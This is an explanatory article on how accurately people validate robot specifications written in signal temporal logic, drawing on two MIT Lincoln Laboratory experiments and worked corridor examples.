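# How accurately and how confidently experts judge robot specifications written in signal temporal logic

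## What does it mean to validate a robot's specification?

People often misjudge whether a robot specification written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating what must happen and by when, guarantees that the robot will succeed. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) measured an average accuracy of 45%, and Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) measured 65% in a follow-up. In the 2023 experiment, participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques engineers use to specify and check systems, were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

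Both teams worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and used a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid. Participants saw a map and one or more STL formulas, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formulas would win.

Here, a specification is a formula or set of formulas that the robot's behaviour must satisfy. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen every hour, visit the other rooms every other hour and stay within wifi range for as long as possible. Once such demands are in a formal language, software can generate motion that meets them. Engineers may write the formulas by hand, and algorithms can also learn them from examples of good and bad behaviour. More recently, AI models have begun to write them. In *STeP* (Torshizi, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language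 model turns a spoken-style instruction into one signal temporal logic (STL) formula, and a controller then carries it out. Somebody has to check the formula because, as *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) points out, a mistake in it will make the planner optimise for the wrong task.

### The language

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL). A signal is any quantity that changes over time, such as a robot's position, its distance from a wall or the force on its gripper. Unlike the older linear temporal logic (LTL), which deals with the order of events ("first the lab, then the charger"), STL has numerical signals and explicit time limits.

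The smallest STL formula is a predicate, a comparison between a signal and a threshold. If x is the robot's position, x ≥ 3 is a predicate, true at some moments and false at others. Tumova and colleagues write every predicate in the form μ(x) ≥ 0, so that x ≥ 3 becomes x − 3 ≥ 0. Predicates combine through "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨) in the usual way. Three further operators bring in time. Each carries an interval [a,b], which counts from the moment t at which one evaluates the formula:

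- G[a,b] φ, "always": φ holds at every time from t + a to t + b.
- F[a,b] φ, "eventually": φ holds at one or more times from t + a to t + b.
- φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂, "until": φ₂ holds at some time t″ from t + a to t + b, and φ₁ holds at every time from t up to but not including t″.

"Until" is the only basic temporal operator. "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "it is not the case that eventually not φ". "Always φ" is therefore false if φ is false at even one moment.

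Definitions of "until" differ slightly on whether φ₁ may stop holding at the moment φ₂ begins to hold, as Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues (2018) note in *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a survey whose authors include both inventors of STL. The appendix to Hurley and colleagues' 2024 experiment mistakenly swaps φ₁ and φ₂ in its definition of "until", but this doesn't affect the results because the task used only F and G.

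The operators' English names can mislead too. "Eventually" suggests a wait, but *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) gives the plain reading of F as "holds at some time in" the interval. A robot already at its goal at time 0 satisfies F[0,10](x ≥ 3) without moving, and it can leave at time 1 without violating the formula.

Operators can also be nested, and their order matters. F[0,6] G[0,2](x ≥ 3) requires the robot to reach cell 3 or beyond by time 6 and stay there for two more time units. G[0,6] F[0,2](x ≥ 3) requires that, at every moment up to time 6, the robot is in that region then or within the next two time units. The robot may leave the region as long as it returns in time. The inner interval is counted from each moment in the outer one, so the last required visit can come as late as time 8.

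Formulas in actual use look less tidy. Siu and colleagues reproduce one that an algorithm learned from data, which includes the clause G[470,491](z < 1.69). Anyone who knows the notation can translate this clause as "z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491," but they may still not know what the system will do.

### A score for one plan

A plan is one complete sequence of robot positions over time. The definitions above determine whether a plan satisfies a formula. STL also has a numerical measure, called robustness, of how much a plan satisfies or violates a formula. Tumova and colleagues take it from Donzé and Maler's *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (2010). The calculation starts with the formula's predicates and works outward. The score of the predicate μ(x) ≥ 0 is μ(x). "Not" flips the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the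 larger. "Always" takes the smallest score in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. For "until", the score at each candidate time t″ is the smaller of φ₂'s score at t″ and φ₁'s lowest score before t″, and the result is the highest of these candidate scores.

Suppose a robot is at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at times 0 to 4.

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
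| Score of x ≥ 3, which is x − 3 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Score of x ≤ 3, which is 3 − x | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The robustness of F[0,4](x ≥ 3) is the largest number in the x − 3 row, which is +1. The robot reached 3 and went one cell beyond it. The robustness of G[0,4](x ≤ 3) is the smallest number in the 3 − x row, which is −1. The robot was supposed to stay at or below 3 throughout, but at its worst moment it overshot by one cell. Both scores come from time 4, so the other four positions could change a good deal without altering either one.

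According to Bartocci and colleagues, a positive score means that the plan satisfies the formula and a negative score means that it violates it, while a score of exactly 0 does not by itself show which. They also state that if a plan has a positive score r, any other plan that stays less than r away from it at every moment also satisfies the formula. In the example, the plan scores +1, so it would still satisfy the formula if its position were always off by less than one cell.

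Robustness measures how far a robot's behavior is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the formula. If that boundary is in the wrong place, even an exact score doesn't measure how well the behavior meets the intended requirement.

### Checking, verifying, validating

People often use the word "checking" for three tasks that differ in what one has to examine. Here, L(φ) is the set of all plans that satisfy the formula φ, S is the set of behaviours a particular robot can produce, and W is the set of plans that the people concerned would accept.

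| Task | Question | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one plan | Does this plan p satisfy the formula? | p ∈ L(φ) |
| Verifying a system | Does everything this robot can do satisfy the formula? | S ⊆ L(φ) |
| Validating a specification | Is everything that satisfies the formula acceptable? | L(φ) ⊆ W |

A machine can easily check one plan against a specification. Maler's *Some Thoughts on Runtime Verification* calls this a membership problem, and Bartocci and colleagues describe algorithms whose running time grows only in proportion to the length of the recorded signal. Robot researchers run such checks routinely. *SPECOLA* (Ampomah Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that scores simulated runs against STL formulas while the robot moves, and each verdict applies to the run that has just taken place. For a robot that has to put a bowl in a drawer and close it, the formulas include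 limits of 140 newtons on every contact force and 12 newton-metres on the wrist torque commands over the last second.

Verification covers all the runs that a system could produce. Maler describes it as an inclusion problem, and it is far harder than checking a single run. Bartocci and colleagues report that for STL it is undecidable even for simple classes of systems, so no algorithm can settle every case. On a small grid with a fixed number of steps, this difficulty disappears because a computer can list every plan. A successful verification is a strong result, but it shows only that the system satisfies φ. One premise of verification is that the formal requirements correctly separate acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, and Maler judges that this is seldom true for systems with physical parts.

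The current standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), 1012-2024, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it "satisfies its intended use and user needs" (IEEE, 2025). In NASA's systems engineering guidance, verification checks a product against each "shall" statement in the approved requirements, while validation checks whether engineers are building the right product. Hurley and colleagues use the IEEE definition of validation. Their task and the one from 2023 are narrower than what either organization means by the term, since NASA's validation includes trials of the finished product under realistic conditions with typical users. Participants in the experiments worked from a map and a formula, so the results apply to validation by reading and reasoning.

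The difference between verification and validation is easiest to see in ordinary software. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that should sort a list. The formal specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A verifier will prove that a program meets this specification even if it ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification's author forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and the verifier doesn't use the English requirement. Amster and colleagues also assembled 182 pairs of an English requirement and a formal contract that did not match it, and all the programs passed verification. They chose pairs whose programs would pass, so the figure shows that verification can miss such mismatches, but not how common they are. On frequency, Hurley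 and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in carrying them out.

A machine could also do the validation if someone had written the user's intention, W, as a formula, since the task would then be to compare two formulas. Usually nobody has. Hurley and colleagues give "complete the task safely" and "watch out for nearby cyclists" as examples of what real users intend. In their experiment they use "win the game" instead, and treat it as though it were also hard to codify. This gives each question an objectively correct answer, but it also makes the task easier than real validation in an important respect, because every participant knew exactly what counted as success.

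Siu and colleagues count a specification as valid exactly when every plan that satisfies it wins the game. Their answer options imply that at least one plan must also satisfy it. Participants could answer that a specification was valid, that it was invalid because no plan could meet it, or that it was invalid because some plan that met it could lose. Without the second requirement, a formula that no plan can satisfy would count as valid, since there would be no satisfying plan that loses. A valid specification need not allow every winning plan, so a formula that leaves the robot a single route is valid if that route wins.

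Earlier studies of how people read temporal logic mostly posed the membership question. Siu and colleagues note that the study closest to theirs, a survey of LTL users, asked whether a specific sequence of states satisfied a formula, whereas they asked about all possible sequences. They justify this change by arguing that an operator is more likely to review a robot's rules than many individual runs. That seems right, but reasoning about all possible sequences is much harder for the reader.

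### A corridor

A small example shows how demanding validation is. A robot starts at cell 0 of a corridor whose cells are numbered by integers that increase to the right. At each step it moves one cell or stays where it is. If it reaches cell 3 by step 10, it wins and the game ends. If it reaches cell −2 before that, it loses. The robot can keep moving after it loses, so a losing plan can visit cell −2 and still end at cell 3.

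Someone proposes this specification:

F[0,10](x ≥ 3) ∧ G[0,4](x ≥ −1)

In words, the robot must get to cell 3 by step 10 and stay at −1 or above from step 0 to step 4. Specialists call the F part a liveness condition (something good happens) and the G part a safety condition (something bad does not). The obvious plan, walking straight to the goal through cells 0, 1, 2 and 3, satisfies the formula and wins. The game ends at step 3, before the G part's interval is over, but the G part still holds because Bartocci and colleagues count an "always" as satisfied on a plan that ends early if nothing violated it while the plan lasted.

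Now consider a robot that waits.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The robot stays at 0 until step 3, moves to −1 at step 4 (which the G part allows), loses the game by entering −2 at step 5, and then walks back to reach cell 3 at step 10. This path satisfies every clause of the formula, so the specification permits a loss. A controller that made this detour every time would pass verification and lose every game, much like the sorting program with its empty list.

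Changing one digit, so that the safety condition is G[0,5](x ≥ −1), makes the specification valid. The robot now cannot enter −2 before step 6. Cell 3 is five moves from there, so the robot would reach it at step 11 at the earliest, one step too late for the F part. Any plan that visits −2 before the goal therefore violates the specification, and every plan that satisfies it wins.

G[0,5] alone does not keep the robot away from −2 at step 8, but a robot that first enters −2 at step 8 cannot reach the goal by step 10, so the F part excludes it. A careful reader who considers only the G part could easily make the opposite mistake and conclude that the specification permits a loss. The guarantee against a loss depends on both conditions, the width of the corridor and the speed of the robot, and it is not written in any clause. If the deadline moved from step 10 to step 11, the G[0,5] version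 would permit a loss again.

A specification can also be invalid because it requires more than the robot can do. For example, F[0,2](x ≥ 3) requires the robot to cover three cells in two steps, and no plan satisfies it.

The corridor is small enough to count everything. Ten steps with three choices each give 59,049 sequences of moves. If a plan counts as finished once it reaches cell 3, the totals are these:

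| Specification | Plans that satisfy it | Losing plans among them | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[0,10](x ≥ 3) ∧ G[0,4](x ≥ −1) | 2,058 | 12 | Invalid, permits a loss |
| F[0,10](x ≥ 3) ∧ G[0,5](x ≥ −1) | 2,046 | 0 | Valid |
| F[0,2](x ≥ 3) | 0 | 0 | Invalid, no plan |

Changing G[0,4] to G[0,5] removes the twelve losing plans and none of the winning ones. All twelve enter −2 at step 5 and then head straight for the goal, differing only in their first four steps. Someone who tried one of the 2,058 plans at random would see it win more than 99% of the time.

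The author could have avoided this problem by using "until". The formula (x ≥ −1) U[0,10] (x ≥ 3) requires the robot to reach cell 3 by step 10 and to stay at −1 or above until then. This is the game's winning condition, and the author could have written it directly only because it fits on one line.

Twelve absurd plans are enough to reject the specification, even though no sensible planner would delay for three steps and then enter the one cell it should avoid. A planner that always takes the shortest route would keep the robot safe under the G[0,4] version, but that safety would come from the planner, so anyone who approved the formula as a guarantee would be mistaken. Preferring plans with high robustness does not help either. Because the game ends at cell 3, the F part never scores above 0, and all 2,058 plans get an overall score of exactly 0, whether the robot takes the fatal detour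 or walks straight.

The straight walk satisfies the G[0,4] and G[0,5] versions and wins under both. Finding it therefore doesn't help a reader tell the valid specification from the one that permits a loss, and finding a second or third winning plan helps little more. Hurley and colleagues required some participants to produce three winning plans before calling a specification valid, and they note that three wins are not an exhaustive search. A single losing plan that satisfies the formula, however, proves the specification invalid.

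## How well did people judge specifications in the 2023 experiment?

Many robotics researchers believe that people can work out what a robot will do by reading its formal specification. They usually call this interpretability, and Siu and colleagues designed the 2023 experiment to test it. For each map and specification, participants had to either find a losing plan that satisfies the formula or convince themselves that none exists, just as the reader had to in the corridor example.

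### The case for interpretability

*A formal methods approach to interpretable reinforcement learning for robotic planning* (Li, Serlin and colleagues, 2019) makes a good case for the belief, using two robots that cook and serve hot dogs. The robots learned by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and comes to prefer those that earn a high numerical reward. In a complex task, it is often hard to tell what behavior a reward will encourage, and a robot can exploit any mistake in the reward. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the task in a temporal logic and derived the reward from the formula. Their software turns the formula into a graph of the task's stages, and at each stage the robot's reward is the robustness of a condition for moving on.

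The serving robot's task, for example, is to serve at some point, but only after it has detected both a hot dog and a customer. Rules such as "always avoid collisions" are stated separately, so nobody has to look for them among the terms of a reward function. Li and colleagues describe their language as "very similar to plain English". They call a reward interpretable if a person easily understands what it represents and knows how to improve it, and they expect this to bring the robot's objective closer to what people intend. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) makes a similar argument for STL, citing its flexibility and how easily its formulas convert into natural language.

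Most papers that call specifications interpretable don't explain why. Hurley and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as an argument that a person can understand a specification if its symbols stand for meaningful things and it is small enough to examine. The case is stronger because a formula has one exact meaning, so two people who disagree about it cannot both be right, and because anyone who knows the notation can put the formula into words. A deep neural network has none of these advantages. It contains a very large number of parameters, most of which don't correspond to anything a person could name.

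These advantages are real: engineers can use software to prove facts about a system because a formula has an exact meaning. But they are all properties of the formula, and whether somebody understands it also depends on the reader. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers confuse the precise semantics of formal specifications with interpretability to humans, and that almost nobody was checking whether people understood the specifications.

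Published examples can hide the difference because they usually come with an explanation in English, which lets readers follow the task without working out a formula. Siu and colleagues reproduce part of an LTL specification that Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas published in 2009 for a search game. The excerpt alone fills several lines with symbols, but the original paper presents it in three pieces and explains each in English. Li and colleagues likewise describe the hot dog tasks in English and leave the full formulas to a supplement.

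Siu and colleagues start from a definition of interpretability by Kulkarni and others, which is how consistent an agent's behaviour is with what a person expects. This definition is easier to test than most because one can show people a specification, ask them what behaviour it will lead to, and compare their answers with the truth.

### Had anyone tested it?

Before running the experiment, Siu and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for work from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with "interpretable", "explainable" or "transparency". The search returned 38 papers, and 25 of them claimed in some form that people can interpret formal specifications.

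Only three of the 25 papers cited social-science research to support their approach, and none built that research into its algorithm. None tested whether anyone besides its own authors could interpret the specifications.

The scoring method came from *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017), which applied it to the reading list of a workshop on AI systems that explain their decisions. Of the 17 papers judged to be on topic, three had nothing to evaluate, and four of the other 14 used data from studies of human behaviour. Testing on people was therefore uncommon in explainable AI in general, and none of the temporal logic papers did it.

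*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger audit from the same laboratory. The team found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and confirmed a test on people in 128 of them, or 0.7%. The true share is probably higher, because they only examined papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and their search terms left out the common phrase "user study". They cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which one in five had involved actual users. They also write that none of the papers in the 2017 survey included empirical testing, but Miller and colleagues' own table lists four that did.

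The temporal logic audit is also limited, because it covers only 25 papers, found in one database with one set of search terms. If they were a random sample, finding no tests among them would still be compatible with as many as one in nine such papers including a test. More importantly, a claim can be true even if nobody has tested it, so the audit shows only that the field had little reason to be confident.

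Other researchers had already studied how people read formal specifications, but this search would not have found their papers. In 2014, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer reported on how students in a specification and verification class interpreted specifications in Z, a language for describing software. According to Siu and colleagues, the students interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79% and incomplete operations 63%. The students did best on tasks that needed little more than recall. Every earlier study that Siu and colleagues found had tested people with at least some formal training, so those studies did not show how well an ordinary robot user would do.

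### The experiment

Siu and colleagues tested 62 adults. They recruited members of the public through a pool of volunteers at MIT and looked for experts by emailing formal methods research groups other than their own.

Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods from 1 to 5 and could explain their rating. Some explanations revealed misunderstandings. A few people, for instance, thought everyday arithmetic counted as knowledge of formal logic. The researchers lowered ratings that the explanations did not support, and never raised any. After these corrections, the 13 participants with a rating of 4 or 5 made up the familiar group. The other 49 had lower ratings.

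Everyone then went through a tutorial on the rules of the game, STL notation and how to read a decision tree. They answered practice questions on the game and on each way of presenting a specification, and received feedback after every answer.

In the main part, each participant judged 30 randomly chosen cases from a pool of 60. This gave 1,860 judgements, or about 31 per case. A case consisted of a map and a specification for the blue team, which had to reach a flag and bring it back to its home region while avoiding the red team. Some maps had no red agents. On the others, the red agents stood still, and participants knew this, so they never had to predict an opponent's moves.

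For each case, participants chose one of three answers (valid, invalid because no plan can meet the specification, or invalid because a plan that meets it can lose) and rated their confidence. Half of the 60 cases were valid, and the rest were split unequally between the two kinds of invalid specification.

The specifications came in three formats. Some participants might struggle with symbols, so one format translated them into English, with each condition on its own line and nested conditions indented. Another arranged the conditions as a decision tree, the form in which some algorithms that learn STL from data produce their results. Machine learning researchers often describe decision trees as interpretable by nature. The corridor specification would look roughly like this:

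| Format | The corridor specification |
|---|---|
| Formula | F[0,10](x ≥ 3) ∧ G[0,4](x ≥ −1) |
| Text | Eventually, from time 0 to time 10, x is at least 3; AND always, from time 0 to time 4, x is at least −1 |
| Decision tree | Is x at least 3 at some time from 0 to 10? If not, the plan fails. If so, is x at least −1 at every time from 0 to 4? If not, the plan fails. If so, it passes. |

Siu and colleagues measured a specification's complexity by counting its symbols, including repeated ones, and by how deeply its parts were nested. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols and between 2 and 4 levels of nesting. Siu told MIT News that each was no more than a paragraph of text and "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

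Participants received $5 for finishing and $0.67 for each correct answer, with another $25 for the most correct answers and a maximum of $50 in total. Correct approvals and correct rejections earned the same amount, and wrong answers carried no penalty. Someone who approves a faulty robot in real life may face much worse consequences, and Siu and colleagues suggest that future experiments try penalties for mistakes.

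The researchers expected people to do better if they knew formal methods, if they had more education, if the specification came as text or a tree, and if it was simpler.

### Accuracy

On average, participants answered 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, which is 45%. The standard deviation was 6.1 cases, or 20 percentage points.

The scores varied too widely for luck alone to explain, so participants differed in how well they judged specifications. If every participant had had the same 45% chance of getting each case right, the standard deviation would have been about 2.7 cases, less than half of what Siu and colleagues observed. A score one standard deviation above the average is about 20 out of 30, and one standard deviation below is 7 or 8, fewer than the 10 expected from guessing at random.

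To find out what affected accuracy, the researchers used logistic regression, which relates several factors at once to the chance of a correct answer. Familiarity with formal methods, level of education, and whether the specification was actually valid all had detectable effects. The effect of familiarity was modest. The result for education is less certain, because education and total score did not correlate significantly when the researchers compared them directly (p = 0.079). Age had no detectable effect.

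The format did not make a clear difference to people's judgements either. This matters for the case for interpretability because its supporters rely on specifications being translated into words, which is what the text format does. Participants thought that the text helped. In ratings after the experiment they tended to prefer it to the other formats, and several commented that it was important to spell out what the symbols meant, but they did not judge specifications better with it. Opinions on the tree were the most divided, as some people found it the hardest format and others the easiest. Siu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar or forgotten symbols cannot fully explain the low scores, since people also made mistakes when there were no symbols to remember.

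Text may still help slightly. If the three formats were equally common, each accounted for roughly 620 judgements. That many would probably be enough to show a difference of eight percentage points or more, but could easily miss a difference of three or four.

Complexity had no detectable effect either, although wrong answers were slightly more common for the longer and more deeply nested specifications. Length may still matter, because all the specifications were short, and Siu and colleagues think that stronger influences may have masked the effect of complexity. The corridor example also suggests that symbol counts and measures of nesting miss some of what makes a specification hard to judge. Its valid and invalid versions have the same length and nesting and differ in a single digit. They are hard to judge because of how the time limits interact with the map.

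People judged the specifications in the experiment poorly, even though these had everything that supporters of interpretability ask for. The specifications were short, their meaning was exact, they referred to positions on a visible map, and many were written in words. These properties are therefore not enough to let someone validate a specification by reading it. Siu and colleagues recommend that researchers stop making the broad claim that formal specifications are inherently interpretable.

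Temporal logic specifications may still be interpretable in a narrower sense. Hurley and colleagues cite a framework by Sanneman and Shah, in which a user may need an explanation to help them perceive, comprehend or predict a system's behaviour. Validation requires prediction for every plan the specification allows. Li and colleagues define interpretability as understanding what a reward represents and how to improve it, which is mostly about comprehension. An engineer might well find a temporal logic formula easier to revise than a conventional reward function, but the 2023 experiment didn't test this. Siu told MIT News that the interpretability claim might be true "in some restricted and abstract sense", though not for anything close to practical validation.

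The experiment also did not compare formulas with other ways of describing behaviour, such as neural networks, computer programs or rules that a person had written directly in English. Formulas may be easier to judge than all of these, even if people judge formulas badly.

### What a score of 45% means

Participants had three answers to choose from, so picking at random would have given 33% accuracy. Their 45% was above that but below the roughly 50% they would have scored by always answering "valid", since half of the pool was valid.

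The scoring was also stricter than it would have been for a simple choice to accept or reject. Suppose a participant answered that no plan could satisfy a loss-permitting specification. The experiment counted this as an error. The reason is wrong, but the participant was right to reject the specification, and a robot with that specification would not have gone into service. The table compares the two ways of scoring for several imaginary participants.

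| Way of answering | Score with three answers | Score for accept or reject |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the three answers at random | 33% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin for valid or invalid, then another for the reason | 37.5% | 50% |
| Always answers "valid" | 50% | 50% |
| Always tells valid from invalid, but guesses the reason | 75% | 100% |
| Average participant in the experiment | 45% | At least 45% |

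With 62 participants and a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 40% to 50%. Participants therefore did better than random picking, so they learned something useful from the specifications and the tutorial. But they did no better than someone who approved everything, and possibly a little worse.

This comparison is fair as far as the score goes, but the two are not equally useful as reviewers. The person who approves everything never catches a bad specification, while the participants caught some. How many they caught depends on the accept-or-reject accuracy, which Siu and colleagues don't state. One could calculate it from two other quantities. Let v be the share of valid specifications that participants judged correctly, and let a be the share of all their answers that were "valid". Because half of the specifications were valid, correct approvals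 made up v/2 of all judgements, and mistaken approvals made up a − v/2. Participants rejected the rest of the invalid half, which is 1/2 − (a − v/2). Adding the correct approvals to these correct rejections gives

accept-or-reject accuracy = 1/2 + v − a.

One chart in the paper shows correct and incorrect answers by type of specification, and another shows how often participants chose each answer, but the text gives neither quantity as a percentage. For example, if participants were right about 65% of the valid specifications and answered "valid" 55% of the time, their accept-or-reject accuracy would be 60%. If they answered "valid" 60% of the time instead, it would be 55%. Both figures are above 45% but would still be poor for a safety check.

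### The lean towards "valid"

Accuracy also differed greatly between types of specification. Participants were mostly right about valid specifications but mostly wrong about loss-permitting ones. Siu and colleagues report the difference between correct and incorrect answers as Cohen's d, which was 0.82 for valid specifications and −1.12 for loss-permitting ones. Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call it large from about 0.8. Siu and colleagues call the pattern an affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is.

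These values can't be turned into percentages without knowing how much participants varied on each type, but the overall average of 45% limits what the percentages could be. Half of the specifications were valid, and participants were right about more than half of those, so they must have been right about fewer than 40% of the invalid ones. For example, if they were right about 60% of the valid specifications, they were right about only 30% of the invalid ones.

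| Correct on valid specifications | Correct on invalid specifications | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 30% | 45% |
| 70% | 20% | 45% |

This imbalance is a problem for anyone who relies on human review. Mistakenly approving a specification that permits a loss puts into use a robot that can fail while following its rules exactly, which is worse than the time wasted by mistakenly rejecting a valid specification.

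The size of the bias is harder to establish than its direction, because the scoring would produce a similar pattern even without a bias. Participants scored on a valid specification by approving it, but to score on an invalid one they had to reject it and also give the right reason. Someone who tossed one coin for valid or invalid and another for the reason would have no preference for approval, yet would be right about 50% of the valid specifications and only 25% of the invalid ones. The value of −1.12 also needs careful interpretation, because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones, and someone who guesses at random among three answers is wrong twice as often as right.

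The payment may have increased the number of approvals. A participant might think there is a 40% chance that a specification is valid, a 30% chance that no plan satisfies it and a 30% chance that it permits a loss. "Valid" would then be the answer most likely to earn $0.67, even though the participant believes the specification is probably invalid. A reviewer deciding whether to let a robot run should reject the specification at those odds.

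The share of all answers that were "valid" would measure the bias more directly. If that share was well above 50%, participants approved more specifications than they should have, regardless of how the scoring affected their results.

Data from an earlier study suggest that having three possible answers does not fully explain the bias. Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' survey of LTL users, in which students and researchers decided whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. There were only two possible answers, so nobody could lose credit for rejecting a sequence for the wrong reason. These participants did better than those in the STL experiment, as expected of trained people with an easier question. For each round of the survey, Siu and colleagues looked separately at sequences that satisfied the formula and sequences that did not. Correct answers significantly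 outnumbered incorrect ones in every comparison except the one for non-satisfying sequences in one round, so people again found it harder to recognise a mismatch than a match.

Unlike the 2023 experiment, the 2024 experiment found no detectable effect of a specification's true validity on accuracy. Hurley and colleagues offered only "valid" and "invalid" as answers in 2024, but they also changed the game, the instructions and the specifications, so their result doesn't establish how much of the 2023 difference came from the scoring.

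## Did building example plans improve people's judgement?

Participants in the 2023 experiment could approve a specification without working out any plan it allowed. In the 2024 experiment, Hurley and colleagues required some participants to build example plans before answering. Average accuracy was 62% without this requirement, 66% with it, and 67% when software also checked the plans against the specification. These differences could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit.

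### Why it might help

The idea comes from active learning in education, where students work with the material, for example by solving or discussing problems, instead of only listening. Machine learning researchers use the same term for something unrelated. *Active learning increases student performance in science, engineering, and mathematics* (Freeman, Eddy and colleagues, 2014) combined 225 studies of university courses. On average, active learning raised test scores by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a lectured class to the 68th percentile. About 34% of students failed under lecturing, compared with 22% under active learning. The gains were larger on tests designed to expose known misconceptions than on ordinary exams.

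Building plans could expose misconceptions about a specification too. Someone who overlooks the time limit on an "always" condition might never notice by rereading the formula, but would find out as soon as software rejected a plan that violated it. Building a plan also makes people trace the robot's route on the map, which reveals the fatal detour in the corridor example.

In the classroom, however, students usually practise first and take the test later, often after a whole semester. Hurley and colleagues' participants built their plans during the test, in a single session. The researchers note that earlier studies of active learning in single sessions had mixed results.

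### The experiment

Most of the 55 participants came from the same MIT volunteer pool as in 2023. The researchers also emailed a small number of people with expertise in formal methods. Everyone watched short videos, worked through a tutorial and answered practice questions. They then judged ten specifications, each with its own map, and rated their confidence. They earned $15 for finishing and $2 for each correct judgement.

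In the new game, a blue robot has 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one space of any of the stationary red players. Participants answered only "valid" or "invalid". They did not need the third answer from 2023, that no plan could meet the specification, because at least one plan always could.

The specifications used words for the operators, such as ALWAYS and EVENTUALLY, and wrote each interval as "from time A to time B". They were not written in full English because earlier research suggested that ordinary language leads readers to rely on everyday habits of reasoning instead of logic. They were about twice as long as those in the 2023 experiment, with 43 to 97 symbols and 3 to 5 levels of nesting.

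All the conditions referred to fixed positions on the grid. If the researchers had allowed distances, a specification could have required the robot to reach distance 0 from the goal and always stay more than 2 away from its enemies. That specification would nearly repeat the rules of the game, so participants could have approved it without looking at the map.

Participants worked under one of three conditions:

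| Condition | What participants had to do before answering | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | 17 |
| Building without feedback | Build three winning plans to answer "valid", or one losing plan to answer "invalid" | 18 |
| Building with feedback | The same, but software rejected any plan that broke the specification | 16 |

Four more people built plans without feedback while describing their thoughts aloud, and the researchers left their scores out of the main analysis.

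In both building conditions, participants made plans by steering the robot through the map, and were told to save only those that satisfied the specification. In the condition with feedback, a monitor checked each plan and gave a hint when it rejected one. Participants who failed three times in a row could give up and guess, but the researchers counted the guess as wrong even if it was right.

The control group could not build plans in the interface, but everyone had scratch paper, so some control participants may have sketched routes anyway. If many did, the experiment would underestimate the benefit of building plans.

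### Three wins and one loss

A single losing plan proves a specification invalid, but three winning plans prove it valid only if it allows no others. Only 12 of the 2,058 plans that satisfy the faulty corridor specification lose, so someone who picked three at random would see three wins about 98% of the time. They would have to examine well over 100 plans to have an even chance of finding a losing one. People who build plans by looking for a sensible route to the goal may be even less likely to find one, because the losing plans are not sensible.

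The new game allowed far more sequences of moves. Even two choices at each step would give more than a billion over 30 steps.

A participant could therefore do everything the interface required and still approve a specification that permitted a loss. Building three winning plans helps only if the person notices a way to lose while building them. One participant looked for losses on purpose: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." If the robot could not get tagged, this participant checked whether it could run out of time. Six participants wrote about considering these two ways of losing separately.

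### Accuracy and time

The researchers excluded eight people who they judged had given up on the task, which left 43. The results for the remaining participants were as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy (mean ± standard deviation) | Minutes taken (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 ± 9 |
| Building without feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 ± 11 |
| Building with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 ± 11 |
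| All participants | 65% ± 15% | |

Each group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but Hurley and colleagues consider an accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most real uses of automation.

Participants who built plans took about twice as long as the control group, but they spent part of this time steering the robot, so it doesn't directly measure extra thought. A question's position in the session had no detectable effect on accuracy, though one might expect an effect if people had been learning as they went.

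Education, a background in science or engineering, and the length and nesting of the specifications had no detectable effect either. But each participant answered only ten questions, so scores depended heavily on luck. If everyone had had the same 65% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation would have been about 15 points, which is what the researchers observed in 2024. In 2023 the observed standard deviation was more than twice what luck would produce. It is therefore hard to tell from the 2024 scores which participants were better at the task, and so hard to find out what made them better.

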